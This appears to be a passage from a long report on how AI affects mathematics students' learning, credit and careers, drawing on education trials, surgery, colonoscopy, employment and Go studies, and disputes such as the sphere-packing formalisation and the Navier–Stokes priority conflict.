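Other trials, including the largest, have found that AI improves learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, in subjects such as statistics, optimisation and machine learning. The researchers asked instructors to design whatever use of AI they thought would help their students, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. Instructors built tutors, practice tools, simulations and coaching programs that asked students questions. In proctored exams, students in the AI classes improved by 0.32 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

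The plausible range for this effect is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Students in the delayed classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so Li and colleagues probably compared planned use of AI with unplanned use more than with no use at all. Two of the researchers behind the Turkish experiment, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on this trial, so the different results don't come from entirely separate groups of researchers.

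Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn under some conditions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than those who could not on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later.

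The time limit may explain part of the contrast with ALEKS, where college students working on their own spent less time on problems that a chatbot could solve. In the experiment, both groups spent about the same total time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. The test also asked for facts and concepts, which someone can learn from a good explanation. Learning to prove things probably requires more practice.

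Two smaller results also favour AI. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials of a tutoring platform for GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at about 16. Pupils who revised with the platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, though nearly a third of the pupils dropped out, more of them from the comparison group. In mathematics, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which AI-written hints produced a 17 per cent learning gain, against 1.85 per cent with no help.

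### Answers, hints and first attempts

Most of these differences fit the explanation that AI tends to harm learning when it does the thinking an exercise is meant to make the student do, and tends to help when the student still does that thinking. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write without it a week later, while students who used AI to explain things kept some of their gains.

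However, people in these comparisons chose how to use AI. Perhaps those who asked for answers were less interested in learning and would have done worse anyway. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by checking that the groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy fraction problems can't reveal much about motivation.

Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the type of help. Their result is good evidence that the design matters, but unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and gave hints, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. GPT Tutor also prevented the harm without improving learning, since its students learned no more than those who had practised with a textbook.

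Requiring students to attempt a problem before getting any help may be more reliable than telling a chatbot to withhold answers. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial required an attempt, as did Chen and colleagues' proof reviewer. A student who has tried to prove something knows where the attempt failed and can ask about that step. But none of the trials tested this requirement separately, so the evidence for it is only that designs that included it helped, or at least did no detectable harm.

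### From exercises to doctoral research

None of these experiments followed doctoral students in mathematics. The closest evidence on highly skilled people comes from competitive programming, where contestants practise for years on difficult puzzles with known solutions. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tracked 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

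After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, with about 6 per cent less improvement for an increase of one standard deviation in these signs. Yao found no clear slowdown among people who had qualified for two elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached the finals of one of them, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift towards these signs was associated with higher team scores, although the evidence was borderline. Yao argues that qualifying rounds without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than avoid it.

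This is encouraging for doctoral students, who have usually passed many exams without AI and have strong reasons to learn. But solving more problems at the first attempt can also reflect growing skill, so Yao's measure may capture ability as well as AI use. The study also can't show that AI caused either the slower improvement or the better scores.

The tests mostly required people to use a known method or recall what they had just studied, after anything from a few minutes to a term. They didn't measure much of what research requires and an apprenticeship problem teaches, such as how to keep going through months of failure. A study of fractions can suggest that easy answers weaken persistence, but a doctoral student who has spent a year on a subject they chose may react very differently from someone doing a 13-minute task for $2.60.

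Newer models could also change the results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of older and newer versions of ChatGPT. It suggests this may be because coursework rarely needed more than the older versions could do. Research problems often do, so a stronger model can give a doctoral student the whole proof where a weaker one could only explain the literature.

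Self-restraint matters more for a doctoral student than for a school pupil, because a school can decide which program its pupils use during a lesson, while a doctoral student usually works unsupervised. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using AI even in a short experiment. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the second, after stricter warnings. These were paid volunteers with little reason to care about learning Trio. A doctoral student has a different temptation, because AI might finish the thesis problem.

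Hints are also harder to provide in research. GPT Tutor and the proof reviewer both had correct solutions written by teachers. Nobody can supply one for an open problem, and a model may be unable to check whether its hint leads anywhere. Once AI has solved the problem, a supervisor could turn the solution into a series of hints and require the student to attempt each step before seeing the hint for it. The problem would then be more useful for teaching techniques than it was when it was open, but less useful for teaching a student to decide whether a problem deserves another year of work, because the hints would show that it can be solved.

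## What happened in other fields when machines took over beginners' work?

The experiments on students lasted a term at most, while a mathematician takes years to train. Other fields have used capable machines for longer. Surgeons have operated with robots since about 2000, and professional Go players have trained with programs stronger than any person since 2017. Since late 2022, employers have been able to give language models some of the work they used to give new graduates. None of these machines does quite what AI now does in mathematics, so each comparison is only partial.

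### Surgeons who no longer needed help

Matt Beane, who researches technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent more than two years studying how residents training to be surgeons learn to operate with robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he describes observing 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 other leading teaching hospitals, along with trainees those surgeons considered average or very good.

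In a traditional open operation, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands. A resident begins by holding tissue out of the way and over the years takes on larger parts of the operation, much like Lave and Wenger's apprentice tailors. Beane reports in *Shadow Learning* (2018) that this training still worked well in open surgery. In robotic surgery, however, one surgeon controls all the instruments from a console and can manage without the resident, who mostly watches.

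Beane told UC Santa Barbara's news site that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, they sometimes had the controls to themselves for only five or ten minutes in an operation, and Beane's own estimate, which did not come from a skills test, was that at most one in five residents at top institutions was succeeding. US surgeons performed more than 693,000 robotic operations in 2017, 73 per cent more than in 2012.

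The few residents who did learn found unofficial ways to practise, which Beane calls shadow learning. Some specialised in robotics and neglected everything else. Others spent their spare time on simulators and YouTube videos, or operated with little supervision on cases at the edge of their ability.

The robot reduced residents' training because it let the surgeon work without their help, even though it made no decisions and did not operate by itself. AI could do the same for a doctoral supervisor. A mathematician who would once have asked a student to work out a tedious special case, and discussed it with them every week, can now use a model instead. But a mathematics student needs only a problem and some time to practise, whereas a resident needs a hospital's permission to practise on patients. Struggling at the edge of one's ability with little supervision was an irregular way to learn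 surgery, but doctoral students in mathematics generally learn this way.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Studies of colonoscopy have measured how well doctors work without AI after they have used it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything suspicious.

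*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Given the numbers of patients, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

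The doctors may have become less attentive when they worked without the software. But the study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may have been falling anyway. The study also concerns experts losing a skill, while the worry in mathematics is mostly that beginners won't acquire one.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) also covered less experienced doctors. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more. Together they carried out 5,013 examinations. The table gives the share in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

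| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and did about as well as before once they stopped using it. The apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent arose mostly because the doctors who already found more polyps performed a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. There is no clear sign that using the software improved or harmed the doctors' own skills.

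A small effect could have escaped notice, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they might have improved more in that time without the software. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little room left to improve.

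The Norwegian and Polish results don't necessarily conflict. In Poland, the doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the doctors in Norway no longer had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

In both studies, the doctors still did most of the work themselves. They steered the camera, decided whether the software had marked a real polyp, and removed the polyps. A model that returns a complete proof leaves a student much less to do. The polyp software is more like the proof reviewer in the discrete mathematics experiment, which marked doubtful lines in students' own arguments.

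### Fewer jobs for young workers

The residents and endoscopists already had jobs in which they could learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examine whether young people still get such jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work, including software development and customer service. They first published their results in August 2025 and have updated them since. Their data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, and cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month.

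Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The 13 per cent reported in the first version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at individual firms. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

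Firms employed fewer young people mainly because they hired fewer, not because more left or were dismissed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from practice and mentoring. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. If firms respond by hiring only experienced people, newcomers can't get the experience those firms want. The Mint columnist has a similar worry about mathematics, though the payroll data measure jobs, not what people learned in them.

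Other causes could also explain the data. Some economists blame the rise in US interest rates, which began several months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued against this in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. In the August revision, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed this gap. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of interest rates on office work.

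A slump in the technology industry isn't enough to explain the pattern either, because the pattern remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. If AI replaces the knowledge people gain at university, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if something else has hurt recent graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education, AI is responsible for less of the gap than it first appears.

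Part of the decline reversed an earlier boom. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so only about 17 points of the fall go beyond reversing that gain. National survey data show a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

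A firm usually hires a junior programmer because it wants software, so it has less reason to hire one if AI can write the software. But a university takes on a doctoral student in mathematics partly to train a mathematician, and that reason remains even if AI can prove the theorems in the thesis. That reason protects students less if their funders mainly want theorems.

### How Go players learned from programs

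Professional Go players lost their lead over machines in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 to see whether the players improved after that match. For each move, the researchers used the program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one Leela Zero would have chosen. On average, the chance of winning was 3.5 percentage points lower after the player's move.

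This gap hardly changed in the first 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players could study its moves but couldn't use the program. It narrowed markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available. Players could now enter any position, try a move of their own, and see how it changed their chance of winning and how the program would reply. Professionals who couldn't use the programs because of military service did not improve, although they presumably also had less time to practise.

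Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned only once they could observe the AI's reasoning. "Reasoning" may be too strong a word, because a winning percentage and a list of likely replies don't explain why a move is good. Players gained immediate feedback on their own ideas. Another possibility is that AlphaGo's strategies took more than a year to spread. Because Leela Zero graded the moves, players who copied it would also have scored better automatically. Still, the grades do seem to measure something real, since the winners of games had smaller gaps than the losers.

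Copying could explain much of the improvement, which came in the first 50 moves of a game; the researchers saw no such improvement in moves 51 to 140. Similar positions recur in the opening, so players can memorise what a program does there, but later they have to work out positions they have never seen. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) also reports that professionals began to imitate moves that AI often plays, particularly in the opening.

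A larger study by Shin and other colleagues, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), suggests that players did more than copy the programs. It covers over 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, the quality of human moves rose, and players more often made moves that nobody had played before. New moves were also more closely associated with good play than in the past. Further tests count against the idea that players merely memorised the programs' choices, though a comparison of periods before and after AI can't rule out other causes.

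This is the most encouraging evidence from any of these fields, but it comes from professionals, who were already very good. Shin, Kim and Kim leave open whether weaker players gained more or less than stronger ones. They point out that top players used to gain an advantage by discussing new strategies with each other, and that anyone can now consult a program that is better than all of them. A mathematics student without a well-connected supervisor might benefit from AI in the same way.

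Go has two advantages over mathematics. Leela Zero can evaluate any move in any position, whereas a model often can't predict whether a student's half-finished approach to an open problem will work. Go players can also start a new game even after a program has found the best moves in the last one, but once AI has proved a theorem, a student can't be the first to prove it.

### Buckmaster's comparison with chess

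New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster compared AI's progress in mathematics to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. In September 2026 he told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that "the game is up". Wright (2026) replied in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* that people kept playing chess and Go after machines beat them, and would probably keep doing mathematics and teaching it to their children. That seems likely, but people can enjoy mathematics without anyone training them to do research.

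In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Buckmaster (2026) explains that he had meant that the race to be first to solve a famous problem was over, not mathematics itself. He notes that the public had no access to Deep Blue, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, while today a program on a phone plays far better. He credits chess programs with producing the most globally diverse generation of top players ever, because they let many more people prepare at a high level.

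He thinks mathematics is still at the Deep Blue stage. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof reportedly took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, at an estimated cost in the millions of dollars, but he thinks computation on that scale may become more widely available. The Go study supports his emphasis on access, since players improved when they could use a program themselves, not when they saw one win.

Buckmaster also acknowledges that his comparison is weak in one respect, because chess survives partly on people's love of watching others play, while mathematics is "not performative". He doesn't expect to persuade anyone to watch a livestream of two Fields medallists competing to prove a theorem.

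Chess and Go also have rules that keep human performance separate from the machine's. Shin, Kim and Kim describe a 13-year-old professional who used a program during an online Go tournament in 2020 and later confessed. Her moves averaged 1.0 percentage point worse than the program's, compared with 2.4 in her other games. That year Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for computer assistance. Players treat this as cheating because the point of a match is to find out which person is better. Mathematicians have no similar reason to reject a correct proof from a machine, since the theorem is true regardless of how it was proved.

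Buckmaster believes that human understanding makes mathematics last. In October he asked readers to suppose that a machine certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. Many theorems that depend on the hypothesis would become unconditional, but mathematicians would still want to know why it is true. AI proved the hypothesis the following month, so experts can now work on that question. Students could have work too, if they can help explain such a proof.

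### When people kept learning

In these fields, people seem to have kept learning when they had time to practise, the machine gave them useful feedback, and others had a reason to care how well they performed. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so the evidence for them is only a pattern across a few cases.

The loss of practice did the most obvious damage in surgery. The purpose of an operation is to treat the patient, so residents lost their part in it when the surgeon no longer needed their help, and those who still learned to operate had to find practice elsewhere. The Norwegian endoscopists kept performing whole examinations and showed no clear loss of skill. Doctoral students in mathematics usually have several years for research, but they may have to set aside some of that time to work without AI, especially if others are using it to finish sooner.

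Feedback seems to help more when it follows a person's own attempt. A Go player can choose a move and then check it, whereas an endoscopist may see the software's box before noticing the polyp. This may be why Go players improved and the less experienced endoscopists gained nothing lasting, though the skills differ so much that there could be many other reasons. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof a student has written in it, and a model can criticise a draft. Both are most useful after the student has found an argument, and finding one is often the hardest part.

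Mathematics is weakest on the remaining condition. Go professionals play for prizes that a program can't win, and hospitals still need surgeons to control the robots. Employers seem to have less reason to hire young people for work that AI can do. Buckmaster's answer, that people want to understand mathematics for themselves, is a good reason to keep training mathematicians. But it will help beginners only if universities and funders pay for understanding as well as for new theorems.

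## What happens to the credit and careers of young mathematicians?

The Mint column is about what beginners learn, but a beginner can learn from a problem and still get no credit for it. A doctoral student who loses a two-year race by a week may have no paper to show an employer. A researcher can also get credit for a proof that AI discovered. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. One respondent had a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs, and was not proud of them, though they looked good on the respondent's CV.

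*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a rule that would separate learning from credit even further. Guo would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for contributions such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. A student who spent a month proving a lemma unaided would get no credit for it if a model could also prove it. The rule may be fair to established researchers, but beginners learn a lot from the parts it would subtract and often haven't chosen their own problem.

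### What a paper tells an employer

A university hiring a mathematician can't know how good their research will be in ten years, so it relies on evidence such as papers, talks and letters of recommendation. A paper is useful evidence only if a weaker candidate would have had trouble writing it. When a student publishes with a supervisor, the university also can't easily tell who had the ideas. A paper by the student alone removes that doubt, and because a newcomer has few papers, one good solo result can make a large difference.

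Some invented numbers illustrate how AI weakens this evidence. Suppose that half the candidates for a job are strong researchers, and that 60 per cent of the strong candidates but only 10 per cent of the others have a good solo paper. The probability that a candidate with such a paper is strong is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. If AI raises the two shares to 90 and 70 per cent, the probability drops to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent, which is not much better than the 50 per cent from choosing at random. Lacking a paper also counts against a candidate slightly more than before, because the probability that a candidate without one is strong falls from 31 to 25 per cent.

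One doctoral student in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues avoids AI in order to develop as a mathematician, but sees others who use it publish more and perhaps look more appealing to employers. Another respondent expects that job candidates will need to have written dozens of papers they don't fully understand.

The most detailed account is *Math is for Feeding your Family*, an anonymous essay from October that Planet Musings (2026) reproduces. Its writer is a mathematician on the tenure track, in a job that becomes permanent if the university approves of their work. In one month the writer solved so many open problems with GPT Pro that they could have released ten papers that semester. The writer considers releasing that many clearly wrong, although by the usual standards an ambitious researcher should do it, and also doesn't want to referee a proportionate number of other people's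 papers.

The writer asked several people what research would now count towards tenure. Many didn't understand why anyone would ask, and those who did said the decision wasn't theirs. Famous mathematicians mostly responded to the crisis by saying that mathematics is about understanding. The writer accepts this but finds it useless to someone who has to support a family. The writer proposes replacing journals with workshops where people explain results to each other in person, but would accept any solution that works.

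Even before AI, papers were an imperfect guide to ability. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes mathematicians complaining in private about the obsession with proving a theorem first, when much of the hard work goes into making sense of existing results. Departments might make better hiring decisions if they had to assess understanding directly, but that would take time to arrange, and young mathematicians are applying for jobs now.

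### Authors and disclosures

Papers would be better evidence if readers knew what AI had contributed. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many proofs came from AI, because authors can disclose very different kinds of help. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls on journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures, and begins with his own. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself.

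Detailed disclosures would distinguish this kind of help from a proof that a model found in an hour, if authors were honest. But if departments gave less credit for work done with AI, job applicants would have a reason to hide their use of it. One respondent to the survey already doubts that people are truthful about how much they use it. Another, who tried AI and found it a waste of time, worries that readers will assume all mathematicians use it unless those who don't can show otherwise.

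The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, warns that AI is threatening the values of mathematical research, often in ways that affect students and early-career mathematicians most. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, the declaration's recommendations to researchers include disclosing the tools they use, taking responsibility for correctness, crediting earlier work properly, welcoming new contributors, and reserving authorship for people ("affirm the humanity of authorship").

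The large AI companies do not follow that recommendation. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance conjecture lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected when the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he considered the result the whole company's achievement. Quanta Magazine reported in November that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Most publishers don't allow this. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work.

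According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The newsletter describes reserving authorship for people as a political position rather than a logical consequence of what an author is.

The people at risk are those whose earlier ideas made an AI proof possible and who get only a citation. OpenAI's proof of the 186 bound, for instance, relies on Stadlmann's estimates, but a newspaper reader would have learned only that a company had broken the record. Putting OpenAI's or Claude's name on a paper doesn't directly take a job from anyone, since neither competes for lectureships.

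A similar fear led to a dispute at Caltech in August, when students planned a "Mathathon," partly funded by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a graduate student, Tasmin Chu, drafted an open letter against it, whose signatories worried that AI companies would take the credit for talented undergraduates' efforts. About 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter, but about as many people applied to take part or judge. Both companies later withdrew from the event.

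### A student's project that a company finished

Sidharth Hariharan met Maryna Viazovska in late 2023 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where he was an undergraduate on an exchange. She had won a Fields Medal for work that included proving how to pack equal spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, they had the idea that he could learn the proof from her by translating it into Lean. They began in February 2024.

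Other young mathematicians soon joined them. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had found a more algebraic argument for the last step, which the team adopted because it looked easier to translate. Gareth Ma, a third-year undergraduate at Warwick, wrote much of the basic code the others built on. Hariharan wrote his master's thesis on constructing the function at the centre of the proof. The theorem was already known, but the project did much of what an apprenticeship problem does. It gave beginners a reason to learn difficult mathematics thoroughly, put them in contact with specialists, and produced something others could use.

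In autumn 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. contacted the team. Its AI system, Gauss, had already filled 30 gaps in the project, including one that the team had been stuck on for months. The company contributed some of these results and then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, told Hariharan over coffee that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* says that this took five days. Gauss then completed the related proof for 24 dimensions.

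Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student who had helped launch Math, Inc., gave the company's side in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. He said the company was too small to work on the project and improve Gauss at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later tested Gauss on the eight-dimensional proof and was surprised when the system produced all of it. He denied that the company had deliberately kept its progress secret, but admitted that in its excitement it hadn't fully considered the consequences. Hariharan's group, for example, had planned to use part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis.

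Avigad (2026), who supervises Hariharan's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the team worried the result would be presented as a success for AI alone. That would have been unfair, because Gauss had relied on almost two years of planning and groundwork by people, most of them early in their careers. Avigad was more concerned that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so a formal proof had little value by itself. The team wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library for later projects, but AI code tends to be long and narrowly focused. Once the credit had been claimed, people would have had little incentive to improve it.

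In the end, the team kept much of the credit. It made a joint announcement with the company, and Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) thanks the team's leaders by name. In April, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) gave their own account of the work in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, with Hariharan as first author and Poiroux as a co-author. But feelings remained bitter. In a June New York Times article quoted by Silicon Reckoner, Avigad says the company's conduct "wasn't good for anybody". Han said the hostile reaction had only strengthened his resolve to formalise all of mathematics.

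Hariharan had learned the mathematics and finished his master's thesis before Gauss overtook the project, so he mainly risked losing credit. The undergraduate also risked losing the training. The team had unusually strong support, including a Fields medallist and the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library. A student working alone would have had much less influence over a company's announcement.

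### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Buckmaster was already a professor when he came into conflict with OpenAI, and his collaborator, Levent Alpöge, worked at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 they released a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They showed that a smoothly moving fluid under a smooth outside force can develop a singularity, where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 12 hours later.

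Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied all allegations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's paper, agrees that a rumour prompted the work. According to the paper, the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, set a new internal model to work on all those still open, and realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge.

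The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI knew. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof also uses a smooth outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered this approach, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was pursuing it. OpenAI replies that it gave different groups of AI agents all four official versions of the problem. Its agents first solved the Euler problem without a force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that success persuaded the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

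Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's products in their research. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the two published it, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

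OpenAI says that when it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, it offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority. They had not solved it, and the two sides released their results separately. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. Like Stadlmann, the pair published sooner than they wanted to. Buckmaster apologised for write-ups that were hard to read and said outside pressure had left them no time to improve them.

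Outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI knew, but by its own account, a rumour was enough to start that multimillion-dollar effort. This is worrying for anyone with an unfinished project. Few doctoral students work on problems that would justify such spending, but as models become cheaper, a rumour about a smaller problem could lead someone with far less money to try to solve it.

In his essay comparing mathematics with chess, Buckmaster argues that older mathematicians have a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and to recognise their contributions. He accuses AI companies of mining unpublished work, private notes and grant applications. He also says they have a conflict of interest because they compete with their own customers using internal models that those customers can't access. This conflict exists even if OpenAI's account is entirely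 correct. A student who discusses a thesis problem with a commercial model is describing it to a company that may want to solve it, and has to trust that company to keep its research separate from its customers' data.

### Reasons to keep quiet

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that mathematicians would have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Some respondents to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues say they have already become more careful. One loved discussing unfinished work but is now afraid to. Another thinks it is now too risky for authors to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. A third belongs to a research group that had agreed to use little AI. After the group presented work in progress to a visiting graduate student, the student sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

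Keeping quiet may be sensible for each person, but it hurts beginners more than experts. Experts have years of private ideas and trusted colleagues to discuss them with, while beginners have few ideas to offer in exchange and often need someone else to point out that an approach won't work. Talking about unfinished work also makes beginners known to people who may later recommend or hire them.

The sphere-packing team kept its code private until June 2025 so that outside contributions wouldn't affect Hariharan's master's thesis. Once the code was public, volunteers joined, weekly meetings began, and the project moved faster. AI companies also noticed the project. If the team had kept the code private, it might have avoided the shock in January, but it would also have lost the volunteers, some of them students.

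Small results are particularly at risk of being superseded. One respondent says that mathematicians can no longer publish partial progress on an interesting problem, because somebody else may quickly publish the full solution. Apprenticeship problems often produce such partial progress. A student who holds a result back until it is complete risks having nothing to show if someone else finishes first.

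Another respondent suggests that mathematicians should ask around more before starting on a problem, as some already do to avoid competing with each other. That works among colleagues who would rather not harm a student's career, but it doesn't protect the student from someone who hears about the problem and doesn't care, and the student has to reveal the problem to ask.

### Staying or leaving

Brandenberger and colleagues received 268 responses between 17 September and 8 October 2026, about 85 per cent of them from graduate students and the rest from postdoctoral researchers. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The three organisers, all at MIT, call this result particularly striking.

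The survey probably isn't representative of young mathematicians in general. It spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people worried about AI had more reason to fill it in. The question also didn't distinguish between someone whose chance of staying had slipped from 90 to 85 per cent and someone about to resign. On the other hand, nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's mass release of results in October, which may have discouraged more people.

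Several respondents worry more about funding than about mathematics itself. One imagines an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher. Another finds it equally plausible that universities will need more mathematicians to keep up with AI. Some are enjoying the change and say AI helps them read papers faster, find errors and work on several projects at once. One who now gets more done is also more pessimistic, and expects AI to take over the remaining tasks within a year or so.

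Money may also affect who can compete for the jobs that remain. Of the 181 people who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 per cent paid at least part of it themselves, and 23 per cent had access through a department or university. Silicon Reckoner quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who told a colleague that any doctoral student not paying $200 a month for the best models was crazy. Buzzard had also learned that Harvard was giving its doctoral students and staff free access to one of them. If employers keep counting papers, students at richer universities will have another advantage.

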